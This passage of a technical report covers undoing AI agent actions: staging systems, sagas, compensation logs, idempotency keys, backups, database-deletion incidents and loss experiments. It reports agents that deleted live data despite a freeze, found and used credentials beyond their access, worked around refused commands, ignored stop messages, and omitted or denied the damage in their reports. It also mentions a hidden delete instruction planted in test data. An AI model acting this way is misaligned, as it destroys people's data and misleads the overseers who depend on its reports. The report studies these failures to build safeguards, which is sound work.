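Software can also check whether an action can be reversed before allowing it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote an entry for each tool that lists its reversing tool, any conditions and any loss. When an agent wants to change something, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of reversing actions and scores each action from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring action, so one irreversible step brings it to 0. POLAR blocks the change if the sequence scores below 0.80.

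Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, while the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. These scores measure task performance, not how much harm POLAR prevented, so the test captures the drawbacks of blocking better than its benefits. Such a gate would be too strict for supplier payments because it would refuse nearly all of them. When an action cannot be reversed, asking for human approval is better than refusing it outright.

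### One check for the whole task

Several permitted actions can do harm together. An agent investigating a computer failure might read logs that contain an access key, summarise them and post the summary in the company's chat. Each action is routine, but the key may now be in the chat. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, use this example to argue that software should judge the whole task before any of its effects become permanent. Their system works as follows:

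1. Software between the agent and its tools assigns each tool call to the current task.
2. Changes to files go into a shadow copy. The agent can see and build on them there, but nobody else can.
3. Outgoing effects, such as messages, wait in a queue.
4. The software records which earlier results each action used, for example that the summary came from a log with a key in it.
5. At the end, it checks all the changes and queued effects together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's rules.
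6. If the task passes, the software commits it by copying the changes to the real files and releasing the queue. If the task fails, the software aborts it and discards both.

In the invoice workflow, the new address and the ledger entry would go into the shadow copy, and the payment and the email would go into the queue. The final check could then detect that the account number in the payment came from the PDF rather than the supplier record, and abort the task before any money left. Cordon's prototype works mainly with files and commands, so a company would need an equivalent for its accounting system.

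A commit can be left partly done. Cordon can make the file changes take effect together, but a payment and an email go to different organisations, and the computer may crash after sending only one of them. Cordon therefore records the status of each queued effect. After a crash, it resends an effect it has already sent only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

A queue also cannot hold an action if the agent needs its result to continue. If the email to the supplier must include the bank's payment reference, the workflow must release the payment first and the email afterwards. While a task is waiting, a colleague may also edit the same supplier record. Before committing the agent's changes, the workflow should compare the record with the version the agent started from and stop if they differ.

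### Cordon's 45 test cases

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent always caused the harmful effect. Adapted versions of existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped the effect in 14 workflows, missed it in 26, and detected it in the other five only after it was permanent. Cordon stopped it in all 45. In one workflow, a routine-looking command secretly changed the computer's remote access settings. In another, a clean-up command stayed within its permitted folder but would have deleted an unusually large number of files.

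These figures probably overstate the difference a company would see. The researchers built the 45 cases themselves by combining nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, and Cordon has rules for those risks. Its perfect score is good evidence that it enforces its rules, but weak evidence of how it handles risks that nobody wrote a rule for. Each case also tested only one adapted defence, so a company that combines several might stop more than 14. Even if the cases had been a random sample of real work, a system that misses 6 per cent of harmful tasks would still get a perfect score about one time in 16 (0.94⁴⁵).

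Cordon also cannot contain a plug-in whose effects it cannot observe. It would not necessarily have stopped the €900 payment either, which broke none of the rules.

The evidence that Cordon can undo file changes is more direct. In all 15 trials of five scripted failures, it left no unwanted differences in the files and the work could continue. The rollback took about four milliseconds. Two simple resets with Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, each left a median of 73 differences. A more thorough Git clean-up allowed the work to continue in 12 of the 15 trials, and failed where the agent had changed file access permissions.

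Staging did not make the agent noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. The agent completed 90 per cent of one set with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it, and all of another set with or without it. On the risky workflows, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every flagged action. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected them, because the tasks ended sooner.

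### Letting the agent undo its own changes

YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' system for staging file changes, also lets an agent correct itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot of the files and lists what the command changed. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot, and can return to the later one if going back was a mistake. Only the user can commit the changes that remain at the end. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in places the user has not yet approved.

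Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage through in 10 of them. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, but they were still staged, so the user could reject them. In one of these, a setup script had replaced the project's settings with standard ones, which the agent considered normal for an installation.

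The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an agent would probably find it harder to notice damage in a real project. YoloFS did not hinder routine work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 per cent of the time with it and 98 per cent without it, and users had to step in 0.4 times per task with it, down from 0.9 without it.

An invoice agent's worst mistakes would resemble the three that Claude Code accepted. A new account number in a supplier record looks like a normal update, whereas deleting a ledger is obviously unrelated to paying a bill. The checks on new account numbers are therefore still necessary even if the agent can correct itself.

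### The saga pattern

Staging suits tasks that finish within minutes or hours. If a task takes days, other people may need its results before it ends. Databases had this problem long before LLMs. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all, and a database usually ensures this by locking the records until the transaction ends. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) observed that a transaction lasting hours or days would keep others waiting for those records.

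They proposed splitting it into small transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect and releases its records immediately. Each also has a compensating transaction, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Either the task completes, or it stops after step *j* and the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

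A compensating transaction offsets the action instead of restoring the old value. Suppose a flight has 80 seats booked, a saga books one more, and four other customers then book, making 85. Cancelling the saga's booking should leave 84. Restoring the old value of 80 would erase the other four customers' bookings. The same applies to the spending limits in the invoice policy. If an agent has paid a supplier €3,000 this month, then pays €900 and later €600, the total is €4,500. Cancelling the €900 payment should reduce it to €3,600. Restoring the earlier €3,000 would leave out the €600 payment and allow the agent to exceed its limit by that amount.

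The last transaction in a saga needs no compensation, because nothing comes after it that could fail. The action that is hardest to reverse is therefore best placed as late as possible. In the invoice workflow, only the email comes after the payment. If the email fails, the software should retry it and leave the payment in place. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery.

Ordinary workflow software now supports sagas. Cloudflare's *Rollback support now available in Workflows* announces a feature that lets programmers write a reversing action next to each step, with its own retries and time limit. This works for a script, but programmers don't know an agent's steps in advance, so they need another way to list what to reverse.

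### Recovery planned by a model or driven by a log

One option is to have a model plan the recovery. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a team of agents that pairs each operation with a compensating one. The system records the data, the operations and the reasons for them, and a graph of the dependencies between operations. If a flight booking fails, the system uses the graph to find the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense and cancels them. Separate agents with short contexts check the plan. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), SagaLLM relies on a model to find each compensating operation and its input values, so a mistake by the model can leave some effects in place.

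Robust Agent Compensation uses a log instead:

1. Software around the tools logs each call as "pending" before it runs, and as "completed" or "failed" afterwards.
2. If a call fails for a reason that looks temporary, the software waits and tries again.
3. If that does not help, it asks a model to suggest another tool for the same purpose.
4. If that fails too, the software works out from the log what the agent has done and in what order.
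5. Starting with the latest action, it looks up the compensating tool, takes the required values from the log and runs it. For a flight, this means calling "cancel flight" with the confirmation number that "book flight" returned.
6. It adds a report of the failure and the reversals to the agent's prompt, and the agent decides how to continue.

Developers can list the pairs of tools in advance. If they have not, RAC uses a model to find the pairs, as it did in most of the published tests. RAC uses the log to determine which actions to reverse, but it may still rely on a model to determine how to reverse them.

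Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two ordinary agents, one of which had instructions and examples for recovering from errors. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simulated customer service, RAC and SagaLLM both had success rates of 97 to 100 per cent, but an agent could also succeed by handing the case to a person without leaving side effects. SagaLLM fully completed 2 per cent of the telephone company's cases, while RAC completed 99 per cent.

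On five planning tasks whose descriptions mentioned the possible failures, nearly every run succeeded, but SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000 tokens per task and RAC 9,000 to 33,000. On one of these tasks, SagaLLM made 137 compensating calls and RAC none. Three further tasks had failures that the description did not mention:

| Unannounced failure | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
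|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines fail temporarily** | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Machines fail permanently** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **The third of three flight bookings always fails** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the most relevant to payments, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. RAC failed one of three runs and recorded 15 compensating actions where two would have been enough. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, both RAC and SagaLLM failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but they show that neither system reliably undoes a series of actions.

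The comparison has other weaknesses. SagaLLM's published code did not work, and Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves after getting no reply from its developers. They also limited it to three rounds of planning. When they removed the limits in one test, it planned ten times, used five million tokens and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensating calls before aborting. This supports their view that planning can use a lot of resources when something unexpected happens, although a working version from the original developers might have done better.

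RAC's riskiest feature is that when it cannot find a compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error instead would interrupt harmless work, since a "print" tool, for instance, has no "unprint". But the tools without a reversal include the most dangerous ones. If nobody has written a tool for requesting refunds, RAC would leave the payment in place, reverse everything else and report success.

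A company can avoid this by labelling every tool as "no effect", "reversed by" a named tool, or "needs a person" before an agent may use it. The software should block any tool without a label. If a task fails after a call to a tool labelled "needs a person", the recovery should stop at that call and notify someone.

### A payment request that gets no answer

Suppose the workflow has matched invoice 2291 to an order, corrected the supplier's address and posted the invoice to the ledger. The payment system then sends the bank a request to pay €4,200 and has received no reply after 30 seconds. Either the request never reached the bank, or the bank has paid and its reply was lost.

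If the software treats this as a failed payment and sends a new request, the bank may pay twice. If it starts reversing the earlier steps, it may cancel the ledger entry for money that has already been paid. SagaLLM's recovery formula doesn't cover this case. When step *j* fails, it compensates only for steps *j* − 1 down to 1, which works only if the failed step had no effect.

*How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, by Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau, warns that the failed step may need reversing too, since a payment provider may have taken the money before the connection broke. Its own simplified example doesn't handle this case. The example moves money from Bank A to Bank B, and the reversal for Bank B does nothing if Bank B's response is missing. If Bank B had already credited the recipient, the software would refund the sender and the recipient would keep the money as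 well.

A unique request key, which engineers call an idempotency key, prevents double payment:

1. Before sending the request, the payment system creates a key, such as "supplier 118, invoice 2291, payment 1". It stores the key with the amount and the account.
2. It sends the key with the request, and the bank stores the key together with the outcome.
3. If no answer arrives, the payment system marks the outcome as "unknown", keeps the €4,200 reserved against the spending limits and pauses the task.
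4. It sends the identical request again with the same key. If the bank has already paid, it returns the first outcome and does not pay again. Otherwise it pays now.
5. Once the bank confirms the payment, the workflow goes on to the email. If there is still no answer, a person contacts the bank.

If one payment request in 1,000 goes unanswered, a company that pays 200 invoices a day for 250 days a year will have 50 unanswered requests a year. If the bank had already paid in half of these cases, retrying without an idempotency key would cause 25 double payments. The company's own check for earlier payments would not prevent them if it counted only confirmed payments.

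An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments only if the bank supports it and stores it for longer than the company may keep retrying. Otherwise, staff have to ask the bank whether the payment went through before any retry. Code should create the key from the invoice, because a new random key for each attempt gives no protection. A key based on the invoice also stops two agents from paying the same invoice, unless one of them misreads the invoice number. A refund needs its own key, so that a repeated request does not return the money twice.

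A key at one bank has no effect at another. This matters for RAC, which looks for an alternative tool when retries fail. If the first payment's outcome is unknown and the agent pays through a second bank, the supplier may receive both payments, €8,400 in total. The payment system should therefore block every other route until the first payment's outcome is confirmed.

Some services avoid part of the problem by splitting an action into two steps. The documentation for Restate, another workflow system, describes services that first reserve something and then wait for the customer to confirm or cancel. These services usually cancel an unconfirmed reservation after a time limit, so losing the response to the reservation request does little harm.

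### Deciding how far to go back

If the bank refuses the payment because the supplier's account has closed, the workflow should release only the reservation against the spending limits. It should keep the ledger entry, because the company still owes €4,200, and the new address, which is still correct. A person can then find out the supplier's new account.

It is different if the buyer reports during the pause that the agent matched the wrong order and the goods never arrived. The reversal then runs as follows:

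1. The payment system finds out from the bank whether the payment went out. If it did not, the system cancels it. If it did, a person asks the supplier for a refund.
2. The accounting script posts an opposite entry for €4,200. If the money has gone, the ledger shows that amount as owed by the supplier until it comes back.
3. The matching script removes the match, so that the order is free for the right invoice.
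4. The new address stays, because it has nothing to do with the mistake.

RAC's current version would reverse the address too, because it always undoes the whole task. Zhai and colleagues propose a more selective rule for cases where a user changes an instruction midway. The software finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and cannot be fully reversed, and goes back to just before it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this did about as well as starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. Here the software would go back to just before the ledger entry, keeping the address but also the wrong match, because it looks only for actions that cannot be fully reversed. The agent would have to correct the match when it planned its next steps.

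A company with a fixed workflow can write down in advance which steps belong together. For an agent, the provenance links in the log can show which actions used a wrong order number.

### Where reversal fails

Research offers little evidence on how often recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after the information was corrupted, or what it cost. By comparison, 269 dealt with retrieving information. The counts are estimates, but the review searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so it is unlikely to have missed much of it.

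Messages are the clearest limit on reversing an agent's actions. If an agent wrongly tells a supplier that a payment is on its way, the supplier may ship the next order before the correction arrives. If the agent discloses another supplier's prices, a correction can't undo the disclosure.

Reversing an agent's action can also erase edits that people made afterwards. Suppose an agent replaces a supplier's old address with a wrong one, and a clerk later corrects it. Restoring the old address would erase the clerk's correction. The software should restore the old value only if the record still contains exactly what the agent wrote, and otherwise refer the decision to a person.

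Other agents may also have acted on the mistake. Sagas allow this because each small transaction takes effect before the whole task is complete. If a purchasing agent sees that an invoice is settled and orders more goods, reversing the payment will not cancel that order. RAC keeps a separate log for each agent, so the company would have to connect the logs to find such consequences. Staging avoids the problem because other agents cannot see a change before the commit.

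Compensating actions can fail too. If a reversal needs three of them and each works 98 per cent of the time, all three will work about 94 per cent of the time. When one keeps failing, Cloudflare's software stops without attempting the remaining reversals and marks the task as failed. RAC's published algorithm also returns an error then. Stopping is sensible if the remaining reversals depend on the failed one, but otherwise it leaves more to clean up by hand. Either way, staff need a list of what the software has and has not reversed, and each reversal must be safe to repeat.

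Finally, none of these systems reverses an error that nobody detects. Cloudflare's rollback starts when the workflow fails, and RAC's starts when a tool reports an error or a user-defined check finds one. In the €900 case, every tool call succeeded. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes the same problem in databases, where a transaction can be correct from the system's point of view but later turn out to be a mistake for reasons outside the system. Staff who discover such a mistake can still start a compensation by hand if the log contains the data needed to reverse the action.

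Delaying payment gives staff time to catch such errors, because a payment that is still in the queue costs nothing to cancel. The buyer took a week to complain about the missing goods. If the supplier had allowed 30 days to pay and the company had held the payment until shortly before the due date, staff could have cancelled it without asking for a refund. By waiting, the company would give up any discount for paying early.

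## Restoring data after a destructive action

Staff can reverse an agent's actions one by one only if they still have the old values. If an agent deletes the whole supplier database, those values disappear with it, and the company has to restore an earlier copy of the data, called a backup. Many databases can also keep a log of every change in order. Staff can replay this log on top of a backup to rebuild the data as they were at a chosen moment.

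In three widely reported incidents, an agent deleted the database behind a live service. All three owners recovered their data, but two relied on copies they had not arranged themselves.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with a programming agent from Replit. The app used a single database for development and live data, so the agent could change live records while testing. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

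Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that LatestLY reproduces, but the numbers of records and warnings are SaaStr's own. Accounts of the recovery differ slightly. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Replit spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* credits the platform's checkpoints, which are saved versions of a project. Both could be true if Lemkin started the rollback himself.

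The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" after some queries returned no results, but an agent's later explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Replit has since separated development databases from live ones. Its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The second incident involved Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of everything it manages. Writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev gives an hour-by-hour account of how an agent used this tool to delete his course platform, DataTalks.Club:

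1. On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev had Claude Code set up a new website on the same cloud infrastructure as the course platform. The agent had advised keeping the two apart, but sharing saved him $5 to $10 a month.
2. The state file was still on his old computer. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again.
3. Grigorev stopped this and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform files to the new computer.
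4. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the new state file with the old one that listed the live platform.
5. The agent said that it would be simpler to remove the duplicates with the command "terraform destroy". Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.
6. The command deleted the live database, the servers and the network, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work.

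Grigorev bought a support plan, which added about 10 per cent to his bill, to get a faster response from Amazon, the cloud provider. Amazon found a copy of the database that he could not see in his own account. He had the data back about 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

This sequence comes from Grigorev's own account, but he had little reason to invent it, since he blames himself. Claude Code announced the destructive command, and Grigorev misjudged what it would delete. Unlike Replit's agent, Claude Code did not act against an explicit ban.

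### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a test environment. When a credential did not work, the agent searched other files and found an access token created for managing web domains. The token was valid for the whole account, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

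Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives Crane's account of the incident. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups. On Saturday morning, rental companies could not see who was collecting a car or who had paid. PocketOS staff spent the weekend rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails, and Railway took more than 30 hours to give a clear answer about recovery.

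Railway recovered all the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account and that the deletion ran immediately. Railway delayed such deletions by 48 hours when they were made through its website, but not through its API. It now delays both. Crane pointed to Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

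Other customers could not count on the same result. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

### Copies the agent cannot delete

In all three cases, the data survived in copies that the agent could not delete: Replit's checkpoints, Amazon's internal copy and Railway's off-site backups. In Grigorev's and Crane's cases, the command that deleted the data could also delete the backups they had relied on. A company should therefore keep at least one backup under a separate account, with a login that neither the agent nor its ordinary scripts can use.

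Grigorev rebuilt his backups along these lines. He now keeps some outside Terraform's control, in storage that retains earlier versions of deleted files. He also switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and the cloud account, although someone with enough access could still switch it off.

Every night, software now restores the latest backup to a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. This shows that the backup can be restored, but not that its contents are correct. To check the contents, a company could also compare the ledger total in the restored copy with the total at the time of the backup.

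Permission to restore needs limits too, because restoring an old version can overwrite good data. Replit lets people restore a database only if they can already edit it. In an invoice workflow, a person should start the restore, and the agent should have no tool for it.

### What the incident collections show

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) verified 244 incidents and analysed 199 of them. In 72 of those, an agent had caused harm in actual use. Data loss was the most common harm (32 cases). The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 cases, including DataTalks.Club) and taking a powerful action without a limit or confirmation (21). Only two cases involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker.

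The researchers also rebuilt incidents offline to test the reported causes. For the Replit incident, they created a project that was under a change freeze and whose software tests ran on the live database and wiped it. In a second version, the tests used a temporary database. Five recent models deleted the live records in about half of their sessions with the first version and in none of 15 sessions with the second. This is good evidence that running tests on the live database is dangerous, but it cannot show what happened in Lemkin's session, because the researchers had to invent details such as the bug the agent was fixing.

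The outcome also depended on the product. Claude Code and Codex each ran the Replit task three times without deleting the records, and both asked for permission because of the freeze. Neither caused harm in three runs of a task based on the Terraform deletion. Public reports often omit the conversation before a harmful command, so failing to reproduce an incident doesn't prove that the report is wrong.

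*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a second collection, covers repair as well as damage. It classifies 695 incidents from two public databases, including many with ordinary chatbots. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no time to prevent its effect, and in 54 of those the agent was working largely on its own. In 42 incidents, the people affected could not undo or adequately correct the result. In one, Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear a project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

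A backup would not have helped in every case. One agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. Even with an old copy of the list, the operator would have had to decide what to do about people who had since moved up.

Like the 290 reports of file misuse, these collections contain only what people chose to publicise, so they cannot show how often agents destroy data or how often recovery fails. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, add that the news seldom covers safeguards that work. Of the registry's 487 records, 92 describe failures without an attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. They could not analyse whether harm was reversible because public sources gave too little information, and 390 records lack information on whether any safeguard worked. Their employer sells security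 products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

Reports can also be wrong about the cause. Of the 253 reports that Wang, Alam and colleagues first collected, 76 needed correction and two conflicted with better sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The three collections also overlap (all include the Replit incident), so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

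### An experiment with scripted mistakes

In experiments, researchers can count the harmless runs that incident reports leave out. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, November 2026) reports how much damage the same kinds of mistake do under different set-ups. The team preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and decision rules before the main runs.

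They created an imaginary shop with customers, orders and payments, and marked every fiftieth live record as protected. A run counted as a permanent loss if a protected record was missing or wrongly changed and the database's own recovery tools could not bring it back. They compared several set-ups, or arms:

| Arm | What the agent or script could use |
|---|---|
| **Permissions: out of the box** | The login from the vendor's quick-start guide, often with full administrator rights |
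| **Permissions: least privilege** | An account limited to working with data, generally based on the vendor's guidance |
| **Permissions: denylist** | The out-of-the-box login behind a filter for dangerous commands, in a simple and a strong version |
| **Permissions: combined** | Least privilege with the strong filter |
| **Recovery: nothing prepared** | Only what the database keeps by default |
| **Recovery: minimum backup** | A backup made with the vendor's documented tools, plus a change log if the database has one |

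In the first part, scripts rather than an AI model made the 22 mistakes tested on four databases (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite). The mistakes included deleting a table, changing every row and running a clean-up on live data instead of test data. With the default login and nothing prepared, permanent loss followed 17 of the 21 mistakes that applied to PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 for MySQL, 18 of 21 for MariaDB and 15 of 17 for SQLite. With the minimum backup, no mistake caused permanent loss of protected records on any of the four.

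This shows that the vendors' instructions work, but not how much work a company would lose. Kaya and colleagues made each backup just after loading the data, and nobody did any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, any new administrator account created by the mistake survived the restore, because the backup covered only the shop's data.

The permission controls were less reliable than the backups. Least privilege stopped every table deletion, a quarter of the mass row deletions and none of the mass updates. The strong filter stopped half of the mass row deletions and all the mass updates, but the researchers wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week, which may have inflated its results. Neither control stopped a clean-up that ran on live data by mistake, because the account was allowed to run every command involved.

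### 9,468 trials with live agents

In the second part, six small models that anyone can download worked as agents on nine databases, for 9,468 trials in all. Their tasks included freeing disk space, cleaning up test data and summarising support notes, one of which contained a hidden instruction to delete orders. Nobody had prepared backups in this part. The main comparison used four of the models and 432 trials per database and permission arm. The last two columns leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, which was stored next to the original:

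| Database | Permanent loss, out of the box | Permanent loss, least privilege | Original records lost, out of the box | Original records lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cassandra** | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| **ClickHouse** | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| **MongoDB** | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| **OpenSearch** | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| **Kafka** | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
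| **Valkey** | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| **PostgreSQL** | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| **MySQL** | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| **SQLite** | 15.5% | Has no user accounts | About 6% | Has no user accounts |

Agents working on Cassandra destroyed protected records in 14.4 per cent of the out-of-the-box trials, but the researchers could reverse every loss because Cassandra by default takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes. The researchers attempted recovery within seconds, but a company that took longer than eight minutes to notice the deletion would have lost the table.

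In 215 of the 392 out-of-the-box trials with permanent loss, only the backup copy of the orders was lost. One task was to remove everything except a list of named tables, which did not include the backup. A company that keeps its backup beside the live data could lose the backup through an equally ordinary request.

Least privilege had mixed effects because the limited accounts blocked different commands on different systems. On Valkey, most losses of original records came from commands that empty a whole database, which the limited account could not run. On Kafka, the account could not delete records at all. But on PostgreSQL and MySQL, it could still delete rows, as many applications need to. In 6 of 36 trials of the disk-space task on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the agent was refused permission to remove or empty a table and deleted its rows instead.

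Some agents also looked for more access, as the PocketOS agent had done. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The password appeared in the agent's results in 106 of the least-privilege trials. The agent used it in 24 of those, nearly always after the database had refused a command.

In at least 149 of 739 damaging trials (20.2 per cent), the agent did not give staff a usable account of what had changed. In 123 of these, it wrote no report, mostly because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. At least 26 of the 616 reports it did write missed or denied the change. The original scoring rule gave a total of 23.3 per cent, but a later reading showed that the rule had rejected some accurate reports.

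The exact percentages would probably differ in a company. The models were small, and the rates varied about as much between models (3.0 to 16.8 per cent out of the box) as between databases. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8 to 26 per cent of ordinary tasks. The 432 trials in each group repeated just 12 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 432 different tasks would.

Choices in the set-up also mattered. MySQL normally keeps a change log, but the researchers cleared it before each trial. On Valkey, every connection opened in the live database, so a command meant for test data could erase live data. The researchers label some important analyses as exploratory because they did them only after seeing the first results. These include the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse and the separate count of original records.

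Kaya and colleagues develop LibreDB Studio, a database tool, and sell a related product, but they tested neither as a safeguard and published their records and code. Their explanations of what each database can undo are more dependable than the loss rates, because what a database can undo does not depend on the model. If PostgreSQL has no backup, a table deleted by a very capable agent is just as hard to restore as one deleted by a less capable agent.

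### A recovery procedure

After a destructive action, staff can proceed as follows:

1. Stop the agent, and pause every script that writes to the same data or makes payments.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials and any others that it could have read. Look for accounts it may have created.
3. Save the damaged database, the change log and the audit log before anyone starts a repair.
4. Use these records to find the last good state.
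5. Restore that state to a separate copy.
6. Add the legitimate work that people and scripts have done since then.
7. Compare the result with records from outside the database, such as bank statements.
8. Move the workflow to the restored copy, and turn payments back on last.

Staff should end the agent's program rather than message the agent to stop, since it may ignore the message. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the Meta director whose agent deleted her emails repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

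Staff should use the change log, rather than the agent's account, to decide what needs restoring. In the reconstructions by Wang, Alam and colleagues, agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. If there is no change log, staff can compare the damaged database with the latest backup.

Restoring to a separate copy lets staff try again if they chose the wrong point in time to restore from. It also preserves valid changes made after the mistake, which a restore over the damaged database would erase. If the agent changed only one supplier's bank account number, staff can look up the old number in the copy and correct that record alone.

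Merging can be difficult because, as the database company Neon points out, databases do not merge cleanly the way code does. A restored copy may assign a new invoice a number that the damaged database has already assigned to another. Reprocessing the later invoices from their PDFs is often safer than copying their rows.

Restoring a backup changes the company's payment records but not the bank's. If the company paid an invoice after the backup, the restored database lists it as unpaid, and the payment script may pay it again. The totals counted against the agent's spending limits will also be too low. Staff should therefore use the bank statement to add any missing payments to the database before they restart the script.

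### How much work a restore loses

The kind of backup a company needs depends on how much recent work it can tolerate losing and how long it can manage without the system. Engineers call these limits the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective.

Suppose a company handles 200 invoices in an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour, and makes a backup every hour. Without a change log, the company can lose up to 25 invoices when it restores a backup, and about half that on average. With nightly backups, it could lose all 200.

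Now suppose that an agent empties the invoice and ledger tables at 14:50. The workflow continues to add new invoices to the empty tables until staff notice at 15:30. The last backup is from 14:00. The company processed about 21 invoices between the backup and the deletion (25 × 50/60) and about 17 between the deletion and the discovery (25 × 40/60). If copying the backup takes 20 minutes, replaying the log five, checking the result 30 and processing an invoice again three, the recovery looks like this:

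| | Hourly backups only | Hourly backups and a change log |
|---|---|---|
| **State after the restore** | 14:00 | Just before 14:50 |
| **Invoices missing from before the deletion** | About 21 | None |
| **Invoices to add from after the deletion** | About 17 | About 17 |
| **Time to process them again** | 114 minutes | 51 minutes |
| **Total time from discovery** | 2 hours 44 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |
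| **Back in operation** | 18:14 | 17:16 |

Replaying the log recovers about an hour of work here. It would recover far more if the company made only one backup a night, but the replay would take longer. Staff have to stop the replay just before the deletion, or it will empty the tables again. The company also has to copy the log to a place the agent can't reach. With a copy every five minutes, the company can still lose about two invoices if the agent destroys the whole server.

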